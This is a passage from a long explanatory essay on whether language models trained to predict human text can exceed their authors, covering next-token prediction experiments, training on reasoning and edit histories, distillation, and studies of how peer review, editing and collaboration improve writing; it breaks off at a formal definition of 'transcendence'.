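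Kulveit replied that human brains also learn partly by predicting their next sensory input. Doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet, because a physicist's sensory input may include the results of a particle collider experiment. Neither humans nor GPTs come near perfection on their tasks. Both have limited resources and use them where prediction improves most. The best possible score on a task is therefore a very poor guide to what a system with limited resources will learn from attempting it. Kulveit noted that some people try to predict lottery numbers, and that the difficulty of doing so is little help in understanding their minds.

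He applied the same reasoning to human errors. The most efficient way to predict a systematic mistake is often to copy the process that led to it, which is closer to imitation than to the actress's superior understanding. Predicting random mistakes would take absurd amounts of data and computation, so a sensible learner wouldn't try.

In a separate comment, Christiano described a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense this game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A program that wins a third of the time has not learned to break the encryption.

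Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only the narrower claim that being an actual human is not enough to solve a GPT's task. His post replied to people who say that a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than that text because it would have no use for the extra ability. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong but still found the post's reasoning invalid. He recommended Nardo's version, which compares what goes into the text with what goes into a brain and doesn't rank the two tasks by difficulty.

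The argument continued in later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One defender said that Kulveit was focusing on the wrong part of the problem. In the defender's view, the post claimed that training still pushes a model to improve after it has reached human ability, and its examples show this. Kulveit replied that he had never denied this and disputed only the specific step about which task is harder.

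The defender is right on this point, and Brahe's journal is a counterexample to the ceiling argument's general claim that training gives a model no push towards doing anything better than humans do it. But Kulveit's objection limits how much follows, because a push can be too weak to have any effect. Suppose one token in a million is a digit of a prime factor that the model can't yet predict. Learning to factor would reduce its loss on each of those tokens by at most 2.3, the loss from guessing among ten digits, or by about 0.0000023 per token overall. Predicting ordinary words just 0.001 per token better would reduce the loss more than four hundred times as much. A network with limited capacity would learn the ordinary words first, and might never learn to factor.

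Christiano's other point was that a model may become useful by copying human reasoning. He proposed comparing how well a model forecasts the news when asked for the outcome directly and when asked to predict a person who thinks the question through step by step. If the second method works better, part of the model's ability comes from learning the steps people take. He expected models to become smart "in order to" predict humans only in the distant limit, and thought AI would transform the world well before then. Until that limit, experiments are needed to determine how much of a model's ability comes from copied steps.

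*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related distinction between what shaped a system and what the system does inside. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. Similarly, next-token training could produce a network that works through a problem in an ordinary way. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post objected on similar grounds that its title describes what GPTs are, while its argument covers only the task they train on. The same reviewer considered the question academic by 2024, since developers were already adding synthetic data and training on human feedback. The question still matters for the "base policy" that such training starts from.

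### People against small models at predicting the next token

The no-limit claim implies that a model could beat people at next-token prediction, and this has been easily confirmed. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess successive tokens in passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, got 56% on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, about a thousandth the size of GPT-3, beat every player.

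Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap between the players and the models came from the way the software splits text into tokens, which the models had seen in training and the players had not. The gap shrank considerably on tokens that were whole words, though Shlegeris and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was due to the tokens and how much to the kinds of words that remained.

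Models are trained to assign a probability to every possible next token rather than just guess one. In a second experiment, 54 people saw a passage with two candidates for the next token, one real and one from a language model, and gave the odds that each was the real one. From 1,640 such answers, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated how well people would do at assigning a probability to every token. People again did worse than the small models. This estimate is rougher, because some players found the scoring confusing, they could choose only 11 different odds, and people are generally poor at stating precise probabilities. In a comment on the first version of the work, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Roger later wrote that peer review had shown its results to be slightly overstated, but he remained confident of the main conclusion.

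Other commenters objected that the game was unfair because the players had a few hours of practice at most, while a Go champion trains for years. One argued that the language areas of the brain may predict words very well without giving the conscious player access to the probabilities. This could be true, but it wouldn't change the result, because the experiments measured how well people perform the task.

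None of this measures skill at writing. GPT-2, another early model, could beat people at the game while writing much less coherently than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor must assign suitable probabilities to all of them. Much of the predictor's score depends on details that hardly affect a reader's judgement, such as whether an author prefers "big" or "large". Broad knowledge also helps, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that this may confound the comparison, because models store more general knowledge than people do. It adds that a model can win at next-token prediction and still plan badly. Much of an author's work over three months is planning, so superhuman prediction leaves a serious gap in the evidence for superhuman writing.

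One commenter on the first version proposed a test closer to writing, in which judges try to tell whole articles by a model from whole articles by people. He compared the existing test to rating a robot tennis player on how well it predicts an expert's next muscle movement rather than on how well it plays. Another commenter objected that if the task is to produce text exactly as humans do, humans are optimal by definition and a machine can at best tie. A novel better than any human could write would fail the test, because judges could tell that a machine wrote it.

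## The view that finished text teaches the product and not the work

Steve Newman, a programmer who co-created the word processor that became Google Docs, argued in 2023 that a model trained on finished text learns little about how to write. "We don't show them writing and editing, we just show them books," he wrote in *Process vs. Product*. GPT-4's training data probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories, but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised their plots. The data also included working code without the debugging behind it. On this view, a model learns to imitate its authors' polish but not to do their work, so its real limit is below theirs.

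### Long multiplication and long books

Newman's example is 3523 × 5573. Schools teach children to multiply 3523 by each digit of 5573 in turn, shift the results and add them up. Nobody expects a child to learn this method from lines like "3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679", which leave out the four smaller products. A model that writes the answer straight out also has to start with the leftmost digits, which the school method produces last. GPT-4 got the product wrong in all ten of Newman's attempts.

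Newman admitted that the example was a bit unfair, because language models of the time split numbers into awkward pieces. The example also understates what finished text contains, since worked solutions are finished texts that show the work, and many textbooks print long multiplication line by line. But very few books include the outlines their authors abandoned.

Suppose a textbook author is halfway through a chapter and realizes that the next idea depends on one planned for later. The next step is to revise the outline, not to add another word at the end. At other times, it may be to look up a missing fact or change an earlier example. Newman doubted that a model could get around this problem by writing an outline and then treating each chapter as a separate job. On a hard project, nobody can list all the steps in advance, because a problem or an opportunity may turn up at any moment and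 change the next step.

He also thought the training penalty allocated effort badly. Take the training sentence "The capital of France is Paris". If a model gives a probability of 90% to "of" and 10% to "city" after "The capital", the penalty for that word is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. If it later gives 90% to "Paris" and 10% to "Rome", the penalty is the same, even though "city" is only a stylistic alternative and "Rome" is false. Newman cited a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words, so most of the feedback a model gets is about something else, though one word in thirty is still a lot of practice over trillions of words.

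Newman saw two sources for the missing material. Developers could record people at work, but he expected that imitating the recordings would limit a model to human skill. Or they could let a model practise and score its attempts. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its Go program AlphaGo on 30 million moves from expert games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. AlphaGo then played against itself and became better than the experts. Go games can be scored by who wins, but Newman didn't know how anyone would score a million computer-written novels.

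### Three ways Newman could have been wrong

Newman concluded that language models were a side track on the way to human-level general intelligence. He named three developments that could prove him wrong:

- Models might learn more as people do, from relatively little data.
- Models might become able to talk themselves through a complex chain of thought, perhaps with the help of relevant examples in training.
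- Models might see so many finished works that they could write a whole textbook in one go, by a deep kind of pattern matching.

He called learning from little data the real wild card and was fairly sceptical about step-by-step reasoning. He thought writing a textbook in one go was unlikely because of computational complexity.

Only step-by-step reasoning came about. In 2024, Newman described two early examples: OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers, and Google's AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. Both relied on training data that showed the path to a solution as well as the solution, and neither owed its advance to greater size.

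By the end of 2025, a standard stage of training was to give models problems in mathematics and code and have a program check their answers. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a review of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), that models trained this way develop their own methods of breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth until they work it out. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits these reasoning models, together with extra computation for each answer, with a massive step in performance from the end of 2024. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026).

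So Newman was right that models needed training on the work itself. But he thought that even talking a problem through would require task-specific training, and that gathering enough data would be expensive and have to be done separately for each task. In practice, models trained on finished text could already produce rough attempts at reasoning, and developers only had to reward the attempts that ended in the right answer. If finished text had taught the models nothing about the work, there would have been no good attempts to reward.

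When Newman returned to the subject in August 2025, in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* in his newsletter Second Thoughts, AI systems still could not learn from little data. He noted that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still preparing to drive in snow. The idea of pattern matching in one go has turned out partly true. In early 2026, Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* described models as making up for a lack of deep understanding with training on an enormous range of specific tasks. But the same essay attributed much of the recent progress to models that find their way through a problem as they go, which is the opposite of producing a textbook in one go.

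### Inferring the thoughts behind a page

Practice with a score creates new work. It's also possible to try to recover the old work from the page, which is the aim of the method that Ruan and colleagues tested on mathematical web text. It works like this:

1. Cut each document into passages of about eight sentences.
2. Show a language model a passage and the three before it, and ask for the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to the passage.
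3. Insert these inferred thoughts next to the passage, with markers to keep them apart from the author's words. A coin flip decides whether they go before it or after it.
4. Train a model on the combined text by ordinary next-token prediction.
5. Use the newly trained model to infer thoughts for the next round, and repeat.

The model learns to think and then write when the thoughts come before the passage, and to infer from a text the thoughts that may have produced it when they come after. Step 5 needs the second skill.

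One of the documents explains principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Its author says that the data must first be centred on zero but gives little reason. The inserted thought adds a reason, which is that the calculated variance would otherwise reflect the average of the data instead of their spread.

In their main experiment, Ruan and colleagues used a model with 1.1 billion parameters, or adjustable connection strengths, which is very small by current standards. They trained versions of it on different material, each for 8 billion tokens, and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

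| Training material | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of web text, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Training on seventeen times as much real text helped less than adding inferred thoughts to the existing text. At first sight, this strongly supports Newman, because the model learned far more from the same pages once the work was added to them.

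However, a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, wrote the thoughts in this comparison, so some of the gain may come from its own knowledge of mathematics. The same model wrote the paraphrases, which account for nearly 14 of the 20 points gained on MATH. That leaves about 6 points for putting thoughts next to the passages they explain. When Ruan and colleagues trained on the same thoughts but mixed them with unrelated passages, the scores fell to 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K. The link between thought and passage therefore matters, but much of the improvement over raw text would have come from a stronger model's writing even without the thoughts.

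### The self-taught version

Ruan and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can't surpass whatever writes its thoughts, which is in effect the demonstrator. They try to escape this limit with a self-taught version, in which GPT-4o-mini supplies thoughts only for a starter set of 240 million tokens. The small model then infers the thoughts for a separate set of 1.92 billion tokens, and they train a fresh copy on the result.

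A model that trains on its own guesses has no obvious reason to improve, so the method adds a selection step. For each passage $x$, the model proposes four thoughts, and each thought $z$ gets a weight

$$w = \frac{p(z,x)}{q(z \mid x)}.$$

The numerator of each weight is the probability that the model would produce the thought and then the passage. The denominator is the probability that it would propose the thought after reading the passage. The method then picks one of the four thoughts at random, with probability proportional to its weight. This favours thoughts that are plausible in advance and make the passage easy to predict, and gives less weight to thoughts that are obvious only in hindsight.

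Suppose a passage reports that a new method cut errors by 12%, and one of the proposed thoughts is "the measured cut was 12%". The thought makes the passage easy to predict, but the number is as hard to guess in the thought as it was in the passage, so $p(z,x)$ gains nothing. The thought is also easy to propose after reading the passage, which makes $q$ large and $w$ small. A calculation does better because each line may be easy to predict from the one before, and together the lines can lead to a result that the model would otherwise have missed. The procedure therefore recovers reasoning much better than findings, just as a perfect imitator can match an author's proofs but has to make up the experiments.

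The self-taught model's MATH scores rose for three rounds and then levelled off. They stayed well above those of models trained only on the raw text, including one that got the same total amount of training. Ruan and colleagues also found that it helped to propose more thoughts to choose from, up to the eight they tried. GSM8K scores fell from round to round but stayed above those of the raw-text models, and the fall disappeared after some training on problems of that type.

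This result gives better evidence than the 25.4% does that finished text contains recoverable traces of the work behind it, because most of the thoughts came from the model itself. It isn't a clean test, since the model learned from GPT-4o-mini what an inferred thought should look like. It also covers only one small model and one subject, in which any competent reader could often fill in the missing steps.

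### Inferred thoughts beyond mathematics

Later work uses general web text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. They cut each document into up to 33 pieces and had a larger model write a rationale for every join, explaining how the text so far leads to what follows. They measured how well the small models predicted ordinary documents without rationales. A small model trained without the added material would have needed 1.8 times as much real text to do equally well, compared with 1.48 times to match one trained with simple paraphrases.

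This measures whether seeing the work makes the product easier to predict, which test scores can't show. Ruan and colleagues had found no such improvement on mathematical text. Kim and colleagues found one, and it was larger on long computer science papers than on ordinary web pages. But the model they used to write the thoughts had 8 billion parameters, far more than the model trained on them, and they worry more about knowledge leaking from the larger model to the smaller one with rationales than with paraphrases.

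Developers have tried the idea in other forms. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) describes adding one generated train of thought to the end of each document, and reports that models then learn more from the same data. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model inserts thoughts at suitable points in the text used for a middle stage of training and leaves the original words unchanged.

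None of these methods recovers what the author did. The model that writes the thoughts has already read the passage, so it writes a clean explanation of why the passage is right, with no dead ends. The explanation never includes two weeks the author spent on a different approach, or a change that a reviewer forced. Ruan and colleagues add that generating one thought per passage is short-sighted and may not capture the layers of planning behind a research paper, a novel or a large program.

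Mathematicians similarly complain that the finished proofs in their papers leave out the exploring and backtracking. A summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a proposal to revive the "motivated proof", an idea the mathematician George Pólya introduced in 1949. Such a proof explains why the author takes each step and which alternatives they considered. A collection of these proofs would teach more of the work than any thoughts a model infers afterwards, but somebody would have to write them.

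### Training on edits

Some of the work does leave records. Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, often with a comment on what each change was for. Schick and colleagues at Meta used these histories in *PEER* (2022) to train a model that plans a change to a text, makes it, explains it and then repeats the process. Wikipedia articles are jointly written, so the model learned from several people's corrections of each other's work as well as from the final version.

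Most texts have no such history, so Schick and colleagues trained a version of PEER to undo edits. It could guess at an earlier, worse draft of a finished text from elsewhere, and the main model then learned from the invented edit. This approach anticipated the later work on inferred thoughts.

Google had real records of how code was written, and in 2023 it described an internal tool that had learned from the sequence of its programmers' actions instead of from finished files. When researchers gave the tool a blank file and repeatedly asked it for the next edit, it first built a working skeleton and then added features one at a time, some of which needed changes in several parts of the file. Newman thought this was an important step but pointed out that the recordings, like ScholaWrite's keystroke logs, left out whatever happened outside the editor, such as test runs or five minutes of thought.

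*Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2024) generates editing sequences from finished programs, without records of how people wrote them. The procedure removes lines from a program in stages, using a checking tool to make sure that what remains is free of obvious errors. In reverse order, the stages look like someone building the program up. Models trained on these sequences did at least as well on a first attempt as models trained on whole programs, and their advantage grew when they could make many attempts.

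The result is surprising, because the invented histories contain no more information about programming than the finished programs do. They never show anyone making a mistake and fixing it. Part of the benefit of a recorded process must therefore come from smaller steps in a sensible order, whether or not any author took them. The gain is much smaller than the gains from written reasoning, which suggests that the thinking between the edits matters more than the edits.

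### Copying answers and copying reasoning

Training one model on another's output allows a more direct comparison of product and process, because the training text can include the answers alone or the reasoning as well.

In 2023, many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined the results in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the copies closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training examples covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but very little of the knowledge and ability behind it, as one would expect from Newman's argument.

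Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried the same thing with written reasoning. Its model R1 had learned to reason by trial and reward. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers collected about 800,000 of the model's outputs, most of them with the reasoning included, and trained smaller models to reproduce them. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for schools. When the researchers trained the same starting model by trial and reward instead, it solved only 47.0%.

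The copies still scored below R1, which reached 79.8%. Imitators usually do worse than their demonstrator, but here the demonstrator was a machine that had learned without detailed human demonstrations.

The 2023 and 2025 results aren't a controlled comparison, because DeepSeek started from much better models, used more data and tested mainly mathematics and code, where step-by-step work helps most. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what the copies learn. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 17,000 examples of written reasoning, which raised its score on the same competition by 40 points, to 56.7%. When they altered the examples, training on reasoning that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2%, while shuffling or deleting steps lowered it far more.

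If the content of the examples hardly matters, the model must already have learned most of the mathematics. The examples taught it how to work through a problem, for instance by checking a result or going back after a mistake. This also fits the failure of the earlier copies, because a few thousand examples can teach a way of working but not the many facts that ChatGPT had learned and the small models hadn't.

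It also changes what Newman's argument implies about the ceiling. Finished text seems to have supplied most of the knowledge and left the habits of work undeveloped, so a model that answered straight off performed well below what it had learned. A comparatively small amount of recorded or practised reasoning closed much of that gap, at least in subjects where a program can check the answers. (The written reasoning may not match what happens inside the network, and Quanta Magazine reports continuing confusion about what these models are really doing. But it doesn't have to match in order to be useful.)

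### Work that takes months

The gap is harder to close for writing that takes a team half a year. Second Thoughts points out that training by trial and reward gives roughly one bit of information per attempt, because the attempt either succeeds or fails. That is enough when an attempt takes a few minutes, but if each attempt is a month-long project, the model gets only about one bit a month.

Splitting a project into short tasks loses some of the understanding that a person builds up over the whole project. When Newman finishes one piece of a large program, he also understands the problem slightly better. Twenty such improvements may eventually lead him to rethink the whole design. If a separate agent handles each piece and then discards its memory, nobody accumulates that understanding. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* describes the missing abilities as fuzzy, high-level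 skills that people use throughout the day and rarely list.

Newman's experience suggests that such skills are improving, but more slowly than others. In early 2026, he connected his personal software to Gmail, Slack and many other services, mostly in one weekend, and no longer needed to look at the code his AI agent wrote. He still made the design decisions himself, and Second Thoughts describes agents as comparatively weak at them. He sometimes got around this weakness by having the agent try every option, since its work was so cheap.

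A full record of how a team wrote a paper, including details such as an argument with the statistician and the reason for running a second experiment, would let a model learn from every step.

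## How far joint, edited and slow writing exceeds one person's unaided work

If a finished document were barely better than what one of its authors could write alone in an afternoon, imitating the whole team instead of that author would do little to raise the ceiling on a model's skill. Researchers have measured parts of this difference in quality by studying people's writing, without using language models. Most studied scientific papers, where an earlier version often survives for comparison, or Wikipedia articles.

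### Before and after peer review

In 1994, Goodman and colleagues compared manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine* with their published versions. The published versions were better on 33 of 34 aspects of reporting quality, though they still had room for improvement.

*Readers evaluation of effect of peer-review and editing on quality of articles* (Pierie, 1996) measured the effects of peer review and editing separately. A hundred readers of a Dutch medical journal, from students to specialists, received the submitted, accepted and published versions of articles, all typed to look the same. Peer review significantly improved 14 of the 23 aspects they scored. The editing that followed improved 11 of 16, with clear gains in style and readability. But 72% of the readers could tell which version was which, so some may have favoured the later one because they knew it was later.

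These counts show that the improvement was broad, but not how large it was. In *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* (2020), Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues checked 56 biology preprints and their journal versions against a list of items a paper should report, such as the statistical tests used. The preprints reported 67.6% of the relevant items and the journal versions 72.3%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. In 15 of the 56 pairs, the journal version scored lower. The item that improved most was the conflict-of-interest statement, which journals typically require at submission regardless of peer review. Excluding that item, the gain was 3.3 points.

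The preprints' scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, more than twice the average gain. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the preprints already scored higher than the average journal version. A perfect imitator of journal articles would therefore report its methods only slightly more fully than a perfect imitator of preprints, and less fully than many authors do before peer review.

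*Changes to Research Article Abstracts Between Submission and Publication*, by Kotanidis, Gorey and colleagues, compared the abstracts of clinical trials submitted to the New England Journal of Medicine in 2022 with the versions later published there or in another journal. Physicians who didn't know which version was which looked for substantive changes in four areas, including the main outcome and the conclusion. According to HealthDay (2025), 59% of the 496 abstracts improved, with an average of 0.9 areas improved per abstract. The researchers were all editors or editorial fellows at the New England Journal, so they had some interest in finding that editing helps.

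*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) found less change in 184 pairs of preprints and journal articles from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A main conclusion changed outright in 17.2% of the abstracts on COVID-19 and 7.2% of those on other subjects, and only one abstract contradicted its earlier version. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* found that 55% of 119 pairs differed somewhere in their outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions, but only two changed their main conclusion. *An evaluation of the preprints* rated the quality of preprints on the 2022 mpox outbreak as comparable before and after publication, and generally low both times. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) measured the similarity of the texts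 by computer, mostly for subjects such as physics and mathematics, and found very little difference.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the New England Journal study and the others comes from what each one counted. More than half of the abstracts that Brierley and colleagues examined had changes that slightly altered, strengthened or softened a main conclusion. The New England Journal's judges could count a better-worded conclusion as an improvement. Peer review often adjusts how authors state a finding but rarely replaces the finding.

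Harder review may also do more good. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, analysed the published correspondence between reviewers and authors at Nature Communications. Accepted papers that drew stronger criticism and needed more revision were later cited more. But this may be because reviewers demand more of papers that make important claims. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same conference papers. Two of the larger AI models it used as judges scored the final versions above the first drafts, provided that the authors' names were hidden.

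All of these studies start from a submitted manuscript, which a team has often already been revising for months, as in the projects whose keystrokes Le and colleagues logged. The studies therefore measure the last stage of the process and leave out most of the difference between one person's first attempt and the published version.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Several researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal gave reviewers three reports of clinical trials, each with nine major errors added. The reviewers found 2.6 of the nine on average. *Keep calm and carry on* identifies them as reviewers for the BMJ and gives averages from 2.58 to 3.0 for the three reports. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers noticed only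 a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials, which suggests that they do no better with real faults.

Many errors therefore reach print and then enter the training data. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. Human experts agreed with 83.2% of a sample of its findings, which suggests about 3.9 real mistakes per paper, plus any that the checker missed.

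Using several reviewers helps if they miss different things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may well find omissions difficult too, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

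### An author and an editor

Editing can make an argument with many steps much more likely to be correct. Suppose an author writes a 20-step argument and has a 5% chance of getting each step wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the draft has no errors is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If an editor catches four errors in five and the author corrects them, the error rate per step falls to 1%, and the chance of an error-free argument rises to $0.99^{20}$, or 82%.

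As with the mathematicians' proofs, a perfect imitator of the published texts would match their 82%, far above the author's first drafts. (Some models outscore every one of their sources, but for reasons that have nothing to do with editors.)

The answer depends heavily on how good the editor is:

| Who checks the draft | Errors left per step | Texts with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 36% |
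| One reviewer who catches 29% of errors, like those at the BMJ | 3.6% | 48% |
| Three such reviewers, working independently | 1.8% | 70% |
| An editor who catches 80% | 1% | 82% |
| The same editor, who also introduces an error in 1% of steps | about 2% | 67% |

It would take five reviewers as good as the BMJ's to match the editor, and more if they tended to miss the same errors. The last row matters because edits aren't always correct. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* notes that reviewers sometimes ask for inappropriate revisions.

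The example assumes that every step is equally likely to contain an error, that the editor is equally good at catching every kind of error, and that the author makes each correction properly. Real errors often come in groups, as when an author misunderstands a formula and then uses it ten times. The example also covers only errors that a reader could find on the page, which leaves out errors such as a misread thermometer.

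An author working alone would also reach 82% by putting the draft away for a week and then catching four errors in five. The example therefore shows what revision can add, but we would need different evidence to tell whether a group can add more.

### More editors, and better-organized ones

Wikipedia seems like a good place to look for the effect of joint writing, because its articles differ so much in how many people have worked on them. Wilkinson and Huberman (2008), in *Assessing the value of cooperation in Wikipedia*, compared 1,211 "featured" articles, which the site's editors had chosen as its best, with other articles of similar age and prominence. The featured articles had many more edits and more distinct editors. They thought that editing improves articles and that good articles also attract editing, and they doubted that anyone could separate the two effects. The selection process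 adds to the difficulty, because editors revise articles in response to reviewers' remarks before the articles get the featured label.

Kane and Ransbotham (2012), in *Collaborative Development in Wikipedia*, studied 16,068 medical articles and found that quality rose with the number of contributors only up to a point. They suggest that contributors to a crowded article struggle to keep up with each other's changes, and compare this to software projects, where adding people to a late project can make it later. Their statistical model already accounted for features such as an article's length, references and readership. Adding their measures of collaboration raised a standard score for how well the model fitted the quality ratings only from 36.7 to 37.3. This probably understates the effect of collaboration, since contributors are the people who make an article longer and add its references.

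How the editors work together may matter more than how many there are. *Communication networks and group effectiveness* (2021) cites research in which articles benefited when a core group wrote most of the text and others made smaller contributions. Without this division of labour, extra editors didn't improve quality. Editors can also coordinate without discussion, by responding to each other's changes in the article. According to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), earlier studies found that this improved quality more than discussion pages did, though it can lead to edit wars, in which editors keep overwriting each other.

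*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) analysed about 20 million research papers and found that papers by teams typically get more citations than papers by single authors, and that this advantage has grown over time. The advantage isn't a direct measure of better writing or thinking, because teams also tend to have more money and equipment, and a paper with ten authors has ten people likely to cite it again.

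In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) report a randomized trial at a medical journal. Some manuscripts got a statistical reviewer in addition to the usual clinical ones, and the extra reviewer improved the papers. Because assignment was random, better authors or richer laboratories can't explain the improvement. The result supports the idea that a group can write what its members couldn't write separately, at least when one of them knows something the others don't.

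Groups can also make prose worse. When five people have to approve a sentence, they may settle on one that nobody objects to, even if an earlier version was clearer. Measures of quality may not detect this. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* reports that, in 446 papers on clinical trials, the average number of sentences acknowledging limitations rose from 2.48 before review to 3.87 after it. A statistician would probably welcome the extra caution, but a reader looking for the main result has more to read. A model trained on the published papers learns to write the extra sentences whether or not they improve the paper.

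### Seconds, minutes and months

Elapsed time is hard to study in published papers because so much of it is spent waiting. A biology preprint typically takes about five and a half months to appear in a journal, and a mathematics preprint takes over a year, according to *The academic impact of Open Science*. Carneiro and colleagues found no link between the length of this delay and how much the reporting improved. Conclusions changed more than twice as often in the COVID-19 abstracts as in the others. Haste may have left more to correct, but the evidence about the new disease was also changing every week.

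The research organization Ought and a group at Oxford directly tested the effect of thinking time. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked more than 800 people to judge how likely statements were to be true. In one task, people made rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a first answer within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes to give a final answer. In the other task, people judged claims by American politicians. They had up to eight minutes in total and could search the web.

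The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. People often began at 50% and became more confident as they thought. Many questions were so easy that extra time wasn't needed, or so hard that four minutes didn't help.

Evans and colleagues then tested whether programs could predict the slow answers. They scored each program by its average squared error, so lower is better. On the estimation task, always predicting 50% scored 0.138 and the best program scored 0.098. On the political claims, the scores were 0.137 and 0.123. When the researchers removed about 97% of the slow answers from the training data but left many of the fast ones, the best scores worsened to 0.112 on the estimation task and 0.127 on the political claims. Fast answers therefore carried some information about slow ones, but the programs captured only a little of what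 people did with the extra time. The best program did not use the wording of the questions, only the answers people had given.

A result from Evans and colleagues illustrates Yudkowsky's point that a predictor of people has to predict their mistakes. They included a program that was given the correct answers and predicted that everyone would give them with complete confidence. It scored 0.216 on the estimates, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people were still unsure or wrong after four minutes.

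*Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that Ought wanted to train fast programs to reproduce judgments that take people hours. The experiment was too limited to show whether this is possible. Evans and colleagues described their data as problematic, and the programs were simple ones from 2018, so their performance is very weak evidence about current language models. The experiment's four minutes are also a poor substitute for the months that go into a paper, when authors can run another experiment or discover that they asked the wrong question.

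### Unedited text in the training data

Much of the web consists of forum posts, product reviews and comments that one person typed quickly and never revised. A perfect imitator of the training text would copy these as faithfully as it copied journal articles. If only half of the arguments in the editor example had been edited, 59% of the imitator's arguments would be free of errors, midway between 36% for unedited arguments and 82% for edited ones.

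The proportion of edited text is difficult to work out from developers' published source lists. According to OpenAI's 2020 list for GPT-3, the training mix was about 60% filtered web crawl, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. Most of the books had been edited, but the crawl combined newspaper articles with hasty comments. Wikipedia contains both featured articles and short ones that hardly anyone has revised.

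A user can get better text than the average, though, as the chess records that name the winner first suggest. In the example, a prompt that begins with a title, a list of affiliations and an abstract would raise the share of error-free arguments from 59% most of the way to 82%, because few hasty comments begin that way.

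## Whether a model can outdo every contributor to its data

Prompting for edited text can raise a model's writing to the standard of edited text, but no higher. To do better than everyone who contributed to its data, a model would have to combine their work in a way they hadn't. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) names this possibility, defines it exactly, and describes training small chess programs to test whether it happens.

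### A definition and an impossibility result

Suppose $k$ experts answer questions, and let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Better answers earn a higher reward, and $R(f_i)$ is the expert's average reward over a set of test questions. A model $\hat f$ trained on the experts' answers achieves transcendence if

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

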